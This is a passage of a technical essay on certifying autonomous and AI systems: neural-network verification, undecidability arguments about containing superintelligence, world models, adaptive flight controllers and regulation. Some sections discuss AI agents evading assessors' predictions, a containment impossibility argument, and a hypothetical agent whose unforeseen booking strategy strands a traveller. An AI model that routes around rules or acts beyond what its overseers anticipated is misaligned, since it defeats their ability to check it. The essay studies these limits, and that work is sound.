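With 300 nodes there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The Reluplex method avoids most of them by postponing the choice of whether each node is on or off. It temporarily allows a node's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the node into two cases only after five repairs. It also calculates the range of values that can reach each node, which often shows that the node must be either on or off. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the nodes, the states of all the others were often determined.

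One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex searched the specified ranges of the five inputs for a point at which that option had the lowest score, and found none in any of the 42 networks it checked. The search required 52,080 splits and took just under eight hours in total. The result covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within those ranges.

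Over all ten properties, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. In 35 of the 36, a network broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues decided that the property was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The remaining counterexample was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which they planned to correct by retraining.

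These results do not show that two aircraft will avoid each other, because that depends on how the aircraft move after receiving the advice. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### What the verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu problems. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that each tool had 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, though some of these problems had originally taken days. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

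*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 3,618 problems and networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest network is an image classifier with about 150,000 input values. But a network's size is a poor guide to the strength of a result, because the range of inputs examined matters just as much.

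Those ranges are often tiny. For an indoor robot's camera, Kaulen and colleagues give examples in which the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. For two vision transformers, the tools must prove that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. Transformers are also the basis of today's language models, but these two have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because larger ones are hard to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that a label is stable would not show that it is correct.

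The proofs also generally treat numbers as exact, while processors round them. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample rose from three to five out of seven. The winner had none under either rule. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks for 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

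### The argument from undecidability

In principle, a solver could always answer the ACAS Xu question by working through all $2^{300}$ cases. But for some questions about computer programs, no method can give the answer for every program.

The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

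Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as its number of lines, which a computer can count.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, which always reports correctly whether a program will harm people. They could give it a program that does two things in order:

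1. It runs some other program $T$ on an input $I$, in isolation from the outside world.
2. It then carries out an action that harms people.

The program harms people exactly when $T$ stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than the best human minds, by assuming that it can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can decide in every case whether to let it act.

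The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops will do nothing else.

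Certification also doesn't require a perfect checker. An authority must avoid approving unsafe designs, but it may reject a safe design that the applicant cannot prove safe. A checker that returns either "proved" or "not proved" can be right every time it returns "proved" without solving the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues think people must accept at least a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but an authority can, in principle, limit those errors to rejecting safe designs.

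Time limits further weaken the argument from the halting problem, which depends on programs that may run forever. A flight computer that makes ten decisions a second makes 360,000 on a ten-hour flight, and its inputs have limited precision. Whether it can do something harmful during that flight is therefore a finite question. Trying every possible input is impractical, but the obstacle is the amount of work, which good design can reduce.

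Developers can choose designs that make proof easier, with bounded loops, small separate components and no means of running new code. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions are unsuitable for a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that even a very capable system could do without running arbitrary programs. That answer is less convincing for today's AI agents, many of which routinely write and run code. Developers can still try to prove limits on what any code run by such an agent can do, for example that it cannot reach the payment system. This would prove that the barrier around the agent holds, but not that the agent's judgement is sound.

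Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a different argument in *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques* (2017). A person or program has to check every proof, and that checker may also be mistaken. A second checker could verify the first but would itself need checking, and so on. Verification can therefore raise our confidence but never make it complete.

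The wrong answers in VNN-COMP show that this is a practical concern. According to Ladner and colleagues, an AI coding assistant largely built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Engineers can reduce the problem by having a complicated verifier output a proof that a much smaller program checks. People can inspect a small checker closely, though they may still overlook something. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

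Yampolskiy is right that certainty is out of reach, but his argument applies equally to a stall warning or Pythagoras' theorem. Regulators already accept some residual risk, so the argument cannot show that autonomous systems in particular are uncertifiable. The remaining impossibility results are narrower than the titles of these papers suggest. No procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones, and some very general agents may be impossible to verify in practice. Neither result prevents an applicant from proving a property of one program designed to be verified.

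### From the model to the world

For most applicants, computability is a smaller obstacle than getting from $M \parallel E \models \varphi$ to a claim about a real aircraft or car. They must show, with evidence beyond the proof itself, that the finished system behaves like $M$, that $E$ includes every condition in the foreseeable set, and that $\varphi$ expresses what people want.

In the shuttle example, the model contains doors but no door sensor. If a real sensor sticks and reports "closed" while the doors are open, the shuttle can drive off with them open even though the proof is correct. Engineers can add a faulty sensor to the model, but only if they think of that failure. A proof that the MCAS software always responded correctly to the reading it received would likewise not have shown that the reading was accurate.

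Cameras make $E$ harder to write, because nobody can define the set of images that show a taxiway. One VNN-COMP problem handles this by joining two networks. The first generates a picture of the taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The second uses the picture to steer. A verifier can then check all the pictures that the generator produces from inputs within given ranges. But the proof does not cover puddles or parked trucks if the generator never produces pictures of them.

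### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this approach to AI systems in general. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic instead of absolute.

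The world model should include every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, but it need not describe anything else. Where possible, it should also allow for more behaviour than can really happen. For example, nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk, but engineers can assume that the pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If a car needs two seconds to stop, they can require every point it might reach while braking to be more than 6 metres from any pedestrian. A proof based on this assumption does not depend on guessing what the pedestrian intends, but the requirement might prevent the car from ever moving on a crowded street.

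An explicit world model would let a regulator examine its assumptions. Assessors could ask whether a maximum speed of 3 metres per second is high enough for a running child, and change the number if it isn't. With a large neural network, they may not know that it relies on such an assumption.

Critics doubt that anyone can adequately model the most important dangers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, while serious threats involve physical systems too complex to model or measure in enough detail. For example, checking whether an AI system's advice could help someone make a dangerous virus would require a world model that includes a good deal of human biology. This objection is strong for general-purpose agents but much weaker for a shuttle on a fenced site.

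Even a probabilistic guarantee is limited by doubt about the model, as with a simulator. If verification supports a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour, but real conditions depart from the model in one hour out of 10,000, the applicant cannot claim much better than one in 10,000. Estimating how often the model is wrong requires evidence from outside the proof.

Some researchers hope to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for future agents that would refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version of it for verification. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by this simplification. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system safe, because errors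 in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to an unsafe decision.

Existing proofs that include the surroundings are on a much smaller scale. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for networks that control a moving system, where the tools must track how each action affects the next decision. VNN-COMP includes some related problems, in which a tool must show that a controller keeps a system safe when it starts from any state in a bounded range. The networks in those problems have at most about 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the whole state of the system and its surroundings.

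## Systems that change after approval

A test result or a proof is evidence about one design. The ACAS Xu proofs cover networks with fixed weights. If those networks had kept learning in flight, their weights would have changed, and the proofs would soon have stopped applying to them.

In the formula for paragraph (a), the approved design is $s$. An adaptive system starts as an approved design $s_0$, but its later form depends on its history $h$, meaning everything it has met so far. If $U$ is the rule by which it updates itself, the claim becomes

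$$\forall h \in H,\ \forall c \in F:\; B\big(U(s_0,h),\,c\big) \in I$$

where $H$ is the set of foreseeable histories. Assessors now have to consider every condition after every history. If $F$ held only 1,000 conditions and a history were just ten of them in a row, there would be $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ histories. Tate, Grier and colleagues, in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, accordingly consider comprehensive testing impractical for systems whose response to the same input can change over time.

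A system that adapts after approval may still be certifiable. Its design changes, but its update rule $U$ does not, so an authority can examine the rule beforehand. Engineers can treat the learned values as extra variables in a larger, fixed system and try to prove properties that hold for every value those variables could take. Their chances of success depend on what the system can learn.

### What changes, and when

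Wilkinson and colleagues describe one frozen model, a neural network that works out how much fuel an aircraft has from sensor readings in its oddly shaped tanks. Engineers trained it on data from a detailed simulation, showed mathematically that its output could not swing wildly between the tested points, and then fixed the weights. The remaining concerns were much the same as for a conventional fuel gauge, except that engineers also have to show that the learning mechanism is off, so that the gauge cannot become adaptive by accident.

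*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a frozen language model can answer the same question differently each time if it picks its words partly at random. But the probabilities stay the same, so earlier tests are still evidence about the current model. An adaptive controller, by contrast, can follow its rule with no randomness and still surprise an assessor who doesn't know what it has learned.

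In a scheduled update, the developer trains a new version and replaces the old one with it. Each version is a frozen model that an authority could assess, but much of the test evidence for the previous version no longer counts. Aviation requires an impact analysis for any modification, which is difficult for a neural network because retraining can change every weight at once. A project by AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, lists among its open questions how much retraining a network needs after a change to a sensor or to the network's structure.

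When a system learns in use, there is no pause between versions in which someone could check the result. The system may learn continuously or at intervals, and its actions influence the data it learns from. Rushby places such systems at the far end of a trend he calls "delayed binding", in which developers settle the final configuration of flight software later and later. Software that rearranges itself after a fault is a less extreme example.

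AI agents that keep a memory are harder to classify. The model's weights are frozen, but the agent writes notes and reads them in later tasks. Suppose a purchasing agent records that a manager once accepted an invoice without an order number. Months later, it may treat that note as a general rule. An inspector who compared the model with the approved version would find no difference. The agent is still an adaptive system, because its behaviour has changed through feedback.

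The memory is therefore part of $s$. A controller's learned values may be a few numbers with known ranges, but the agent's notes can contain any text, including text that a stranger has emailed to influence the agent. A company can restore the approved agent by deleting the notes after each task, but it then loses whatever was useful in them.

### Adaptive software and the DO-178 objectives

DO-178C does not forbid software that learns, but the evidence needed to certify it is difficult to produce. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed 25 topics from the previous edition, DO-178B, and judged 19 of them no harder for adaptive software. Developers can still write coding standards, control versions and keep quality records. The six harder topics were performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases,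 the certification plan and life cycle data. The last two depend partly on the other four.

Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin replied that a company can write all the documents, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether they are adequate. Authorities judge adequacy partly by precedent, and no adaptive flight control system had been certified for American civil airspace.

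Wilkinson and colleagues made a more detailed comparison for one kind of flight controller. It keeps estimating how the aircraft responds, but uses the new values only when a failure, a monitoring system or the pilot triggers the change. The comparison found more difficulties than Jacklin's:

| Task under DO-178 | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Breaking requirements down into code | The stability of the whole system has to survive every step, and the software's behaviour varies with what it has learned |
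| Tracing code to requirements | Reviewers cannot easily show that the trace covers all the behaviour the software may acquire, or that it has no unintended functions |
| Finding the worst-case use of memory and processing time | The load can depend on the learned values |
| Testing against requirements | There are too many learned states, and testers may not know what the right output is in each |
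| Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise | Tests can run every branch of the program without trying every learned value |
| Qualifying the development and test tools | Some tools would have to reproduce the complete evolving behaviour |

Wilkinson and colleagues saw little or no added difficulty in meeting other objectives, including building the executable program, following coding standards, keeping the program separate from other software and explaining unexpected test results. They ran out of resources before finishing the table, and it lists difficulties without proving that any objective is impossible to meet.

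One proposal is to do most of the certification work before anyone writes code. Engineers would first build a safety case and use it to determine when adaptation may start, the permitted range for every learned value, and the response if a value leaves its range. They would then prove mathematically that the controller is stable and that its learning converges. During software assurance, they would show that the program preserves these properties, relying more on analysis and less on testing.

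Wilkinson and colleagues thought this could fit within the existing regulations without major change. But they listed methods that did not yet exist, including ways to sort the learned states into a manageable number of groups and to measure how many of those states the evidence covers. In a wider survey for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) sorted adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identified certification gaps for each. They saw serious barriers to deploying such software.

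### A proof of stability, step by step

A very small adaptive controller shows both how such a proof works and how it can mislead. Let $x$ be an aircraft's deviation from the pitch angle the pilot wants. Left alone, the deviation changes at a rate $a$ times its size, so it grows if $a$ is positive. The controller applies a correction $u$ in proportion to the deviation, and the factor $k$ is called the gain:

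$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2$$

If engineers knew $a$, they could choose any fixed gain larger than $a$, and the deviation would die away. Here they don't know $a$, perhaps because damage has changed the aircraft. The third equation therefore raises the gain whenever there is a deviation, at a speed set by the positive learning rate $\gamma$.

To prove that this works, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Take any number $k^*$ larger than $a$. The controller doesn't need to know it. Then define

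$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = x\,\frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{k-k^*}{\gamma}\,\frac{dk}{dt} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = -(k^*-a)\,x^2$$

which is never positive. Since $V$ cannot grow, neither $x$ nor $k$ can grow without limit. The gain never falls, so it must settle at some final value. Its total increase is $\gamma$ times the sum of $x^2$ over time, so that sum is finite too. The deviation cannot change arbitrarily fast, so a finite sum is possible only if $x$ goes to zero.

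The proof covers every starting deviation and every value of $a$, which no test programme could do. It also shows that a claim can be proved for all histories of the kind the equations describe.

History still leaves its mark on the gain. While the controller works, the quantity $(k-a)^2 + \gamma x^2$ stays constant, so after a sudden deviation of size $x_0$ the gain ends at

$$k_{\text{final}} = a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + \gamma x_0^2}$$

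With $a = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and an initial gain of zero, one upset of size 1 raises the gain to 1, and 100 such upsets raise it to 10 if each begins after the previous one has died away. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical controllers can therefore respond quite differently a year later.

### Where the proved controller fails

Now add a small constant push $d$, such as a slight asymmetry in the wings:

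$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a-k)x + d$$

If the gain settled at a value above $a$, the deviation would settle at $d/(k-a)$, which is not zero. But the rule raises the gain whenever the deviation is not zero, so the gain cannot settle there. At a value of $a$ or below, the deviation would keep growing and push the gain up even faster. The gain therefore grows without limit. Once it is large, the deviation is about $d/k$ and the gain follows

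$$\frac{dk}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma d^2}{k^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \approx (3\gamma d^2 t)^{1/3}$$

An adaptive controller's learned parameter can grow without bound, which engineers call parameter drift. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, gives an example in which a bounded disturbance and a bounded control signal together cause this. The deviation shrinks as the parameter grows, so anyone who watches only the performance will think the controller is improving.

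A high gain does no harm in these equations, but it does in a real aircraft, because the actuators that move the control surfaces take time to respond. Suppose that the correction arrives $T$ seconds late, and let $a = 0$ and $d = 0$ to keep the calculation short. For a fixed gain,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-T)$$

Try a steady oscillation, $x = \sin \omega t$. The left side is $\omega \cos \omega t$. If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that $\omega T = \pi/2$, the right side is $k\cos \omega t$. The two sides agree when $\omega = k$, which means

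$$kT = \frac{\pi}{2}$$

Oscillations die out below this limit and grow above it. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the gain must stay below about 15.7.

With both the push and the delay present, and $\gamma = d = 1$ in suitable units, the gain reaches 15.7 after roughly $15.7^3/3 \approx 1{,}290$ seconds, or between 21 and 22 minutes. By then the deviation has shrunk to about 0.06, and a 20-minute test that recorded only the average deviation would have shown steady progress. Then the aircraft begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases $x^2$, so the rule raises the gain further, and the rule has no way to lower it again.

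This is consistent with the proof, whose model of the surroundings ($E$ in the notation of formal verification) contained no constant push and no delay. The proof therefore did not apply to an aircraft that had both. Engineers would also have had no warning from the proof because, as Nguyen notes, standard Lyapunov theory does not show how close a system is to instability. For a fixed gain $k$, they could have calculated the longest tolerable delay, $\pi/(2k)$, and checked it once, but here that margin shrinks during the flight.

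### Rohrs's simulations and the X-15

By the early 1980s, control theorists had published stability proofs for several families of adaptive controller. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated such controllers on a system slightly more complicated than the proofs assumed. Its main response was the simple one the controllers were designed for, but it also had a fast, well-damped component that most engineers would have left out of their model. A standard stability calculation shows that, with fixed feedback, this system is stable at any gain up to about 17.

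The adaptive rules could push the gain beyond such limits. Rohrs and colleagues found that this could happen when commands oscillated at particular frequencies, or when there were disturbances at any frequency, including constant ones. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence in practice. Their conclusion applied to the algorithms of the time, not to adaptation in general, and researchers have since done much work to make the rules more robust.

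An aircraft had already crashed in conditions that its adaptive controller handled badly. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an American rocket plane, broke up during a high-altitude flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Unlike the controller described above, its control system kept the gain as high as possible by raising it until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowering it.

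An electrical disturbance during the climb and a misread instrument seem to have started the trouble. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the control system then fell into a rapid pitching oscillation and did not reduce its gain as the aircraft descended into thicker air. The accident board attributed the loss of heading to the pilot and the break-up to the oscillation.

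Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, attributes the crash and the pilot's death to adaptive control, while Nguyen gives it as an example of lost robustness. Nguyen's description fits the events better, because the adaptive system did not cause the spin. The system failed far outside normal flight, where people most hope adaptation will help. The aircraft had made 64 earlier flights, so its record would not have revealed the problem.

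### Limits on what the controller may learn

Engineers can repair the small controller in several ways. They can stop the learning when the deviation is small, so that a slight push doesn't drive the gain up forever. They can make the gain decay slowly by changing the rule to $dk/dt = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$, with a small positive $\sigma$. Or they can cap the gain. Nguyen warns that such measures make the aircraft follow commands less closely, and that a large change in its dynamics can still make it unstable.

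A cap makes the certification claim much simpler. If the learned values $\theta$ always stay in a permitted set $\Theta$, assessors can forget about histories and check

$$\forall \theta \in \Theta,\ \forall c \in F:\; B(s_\theta, c) \in I$$

They also have to check the changes between settings, because a system that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable if it moves between them too quickly.

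In the example with a delay of a tenth of a second, suppose engineers can show that damage never raises $a$ above 5. Any gain $k$ between 5 and about 12.7 then keeps the aircraft stable for every $a$ from 0 to 5, so they could permit gains from 6 to 12. If $a$ rises further, the range of workable gains narrows, and at $a = 10$ it vanishes, so no rule for choosing $k$ can keep the aircraft stable.

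But if every gain from 6 to 12 is safe in every foreseeable condition, then so is a fixed gain of 8. The same reasoning applies to the general formula. An applicant who proves that every permitted setting is safe has also shown that the aircraft would be safe without adaptation, though adaptation may still save fuel or give a smoother ride.

Wilkinson and colleagues see little difficulty in setting bounds on a learned value that only improves efficiency, since the system can return to a conventional fixed value if learning goes wrong. For a controller that reconfigures itself after severe damage, they warn that there may be no suitable bounds and no backup to return to. Rushby likewise finds adaptive control attractive for fine-tuning an aircraft's trim if a conventional controller can take over. But he doubts that anyone can usefully state in advance what damage an adaptive controller should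 handle, since any part of any surface might come off, cleanly or not.

When no single setting is safe in every condition, the applicant must show that the controller will find a setting that suits the present condition before the aircraft is lost. In 2018 Nguyen knew of no analytical or formal method for verifying that learned values reach the correct solution within a given time. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss designs such as L1 adaptive control, which separate the speed of learning from the controller's robustness and come with mathematical guarantees of stability. Those guarantees also depend on assumptions about the aircraft.

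A learning controller can go wrong even in smooth flight. It learns from the aircraft's response to its commands, and when there is little response, it may begin to fit the noise in its sensors. As remedies, Jacklin describes adding a small test signal, which makes steady flight a little worse, or switching the learning off when the error is low. He considers it difficult to verify the effects of noise analytically, or remedies such as switching the learning off. Ten years after his paper, Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace.

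### What regulators allow to change

Aviation authorities have responded to machine learning mainly by keeping the approved design fixed. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes learning in use. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also from 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate assurance problems. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, also starts with models trained offline and then frozen.

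Much of this is unfinished. The FAA document is a plan rather than a rule. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, ED-324 is still in development, with a target date of December 2026, and EASA's guidance on trustworthy AI is a proposal, NPA 2025-07. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence needed for learned aircraft components also concentrates on static networks trained offline.

None of these documents offers a way to certify adaptation. They allow none between approvals, so a retrained model must go back to the authority as a design change. This is a sensible starting point because anyone can prove little about learning in use, and it keeps $s$ fixed between approvals, which the rest of the evidence depends on.

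A frozen model can still become unsuitable as new aircraft types appear, sensors age and airports repaint their markings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a single snapshot before deployment therefore fits such systems poorly. For example, a shift in the data might invalidate the measurements on which engineers based a safety threshold, even if it doesn't make operation unsafe straight away. The paper recommends that developers maintain their evidence throughout the system's life, but acknowledges that they still need principled rules for doing so.

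Medical regulators have gone further. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

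Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, which must meet the plan's criteria too. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

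The authority in effect approves a gate through which every later version must pass. Its protection depends on how well the gate works after repeated use. Imagine that an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A plan could also allow performance to decline slowly if it compared each version only with the one before. Ten updates could each pass while losing one percentage point, for a total loss of ten points. Comparing each version with the original device and testing it on fresh images would avoid most of this decline.

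The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system must have it assessed again. But if the system continues to learn in use, a change does not require a new assessment if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that such a system's biased outputs will feed back into its later learning.

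The provision is broader than the FDA's but in some ways weaker. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes. Providers do not yet have to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and most of those requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, EU lawmakers must take them into account when they write rules for each of those industries.

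The American and European provisions both permit learning after approval, but only within bounds written down beforehand. This suits fracture detection, where a company can say in advance what will change and how it will measure the result. Nobody can do that for a flight controller that has to cope with unforeseen damage, because the necessary change isn't known until the damage occurs. An AI agent's provider can easily state in advance that the agent will store notes in memory, but it is much harder to state how those notes will change what the agent does.

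## Cognitive uncontainability: strategies the certifier did not think of

Even an AI agent that keeps no notes may find a way to complete its task that its assessors never considered. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the text is one of his many entries on the subject in Arbital, an online reference work.

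### An observer, an agent and a domain

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and on the domain, meaning the range of options being considered. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. The same novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not knock over the board.

Superior intelligence gives no advantage in tic-tac-toe, because the game can unfold in only 255,168 ways and a person who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect opponent. *Rich domain*, a companion entry, defines a rich domain as one that is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and whose known rules do not easily exclude a given event. Chess has the first feature, since nobody can search all its games, but it largely lacks the second, since its rules easily exclude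 events such as a bishop moving to a square of the other colour. The internet has both features.

An agent can surprise its observers even if it is less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky points out that it might search a part of the domain that people handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. An authority therefore cannot ignore the problem just because a system is not very intelligent.

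In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that the observer does not. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise the air conditioner as a solution because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

The strong form is much worse for a certifier than the ordinary weak form. In the weak form, reviewers would see the danger of a strategy once someone described it, so more reviewers, more time or a hired team of attackers may find it. In the strong form, reviewers could list the strategy and still dismiss it as harmless. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that observers in this position may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the agent could succeed.

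### Predicting a better player

Greater intelligence is still the classic cause of cognitive uncontainability. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about characters smarter than himself.

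Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how observers become less sure of a program's next move and more sure of the final result as they come to trust its skill.

In a thought experiment from the same entry, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make next, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has identical expectations of both players on any one turn, yet expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. A move that the observer thought had a 5% chance is probably a strong one if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

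Reliability engineers mostly deal with surprises like RandomBlue's. A worn valve departs from its usual behaviour by chance, and normally does its job worse as a result. But a capable agent that departs from what its assessors expected may have found a better route to its goal, and that route may go around a rule. If assessors could predict each of an agent's actions with 95% accuracy, and their errors were independent, they would predict every action in a 50-action task only $0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$ of the time. They also could not assume that the actions they missed were random and harmless.

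### Conditions that the system creates

A list of foreseeable operating conditions usually covers external events that may affect a system, such as ice forming on a vane, a car cutting in, or a substation catching fire. A system that can invent strategies also creates new conditions through its own actions.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to get an employee home cheaply and reliably. The assessors have considered full flights, price changes and declined cards. The agent reserves refundable seats on four flights, planning to cancel three. The airline's software treats the overlapping bookings as duplicates and cancels all four, and the employee spends the night at the airport. The agent had permission to make each booking, and no component failed. But the assessors had not considered a traveller with four seats, because the situation would not have arisen without the agent.

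The formula for paragraph (a) treats the conditions in $F$ as given. To include the system's influence on them, let $g(c,a,w)$ be the condition that results when the system takes action $a$ in condition $c$ while the surroundings do $w$, and let $W$ be the events that the assessors consider. They then also need

$$\forall c \in F,\ \forall w \in W:\; g\big(c,\,B(s,c),\,w\big) \in F$$

which means that nothing the system does in a listed condition may lead to an unlisted one. A stall warning comes close to meeting this requirement because all it can do is shake the control column. MCAS had more influence on its surroundings. Each activation that the pilots did not fully correct left the aircraft further out of trim for the next.

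An agent with 20 tools that takes 30 steps can use them in $20^{30}$, or about $10^{39}$, different sequences. That number alone does not make checking impossible, since a model checker can cover endless sequences of events for a shuttle with only a few states. But the travel agent deals with airlines, websites and people whose responses nobody has modelled. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes a warning by Seshia and colleagues that engineers may be unable even to identify which features of the environment a model must include.

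According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, regulators who keep assuming that people can identify the possible problems beforehand will stifle autonomous systems in all but the most static environments.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* also quotes a more sweeping claim by the verification researcher Klein that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe. This holds only if the behaviour is unexpected in a way that affects safety. A lottery machine, for example, draws numbers that nobody expects, but it draws only the numbers on its balls.

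### Yampolskiy's unpredictability proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to turn Vinge's difficulty into an impossibility result. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

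1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

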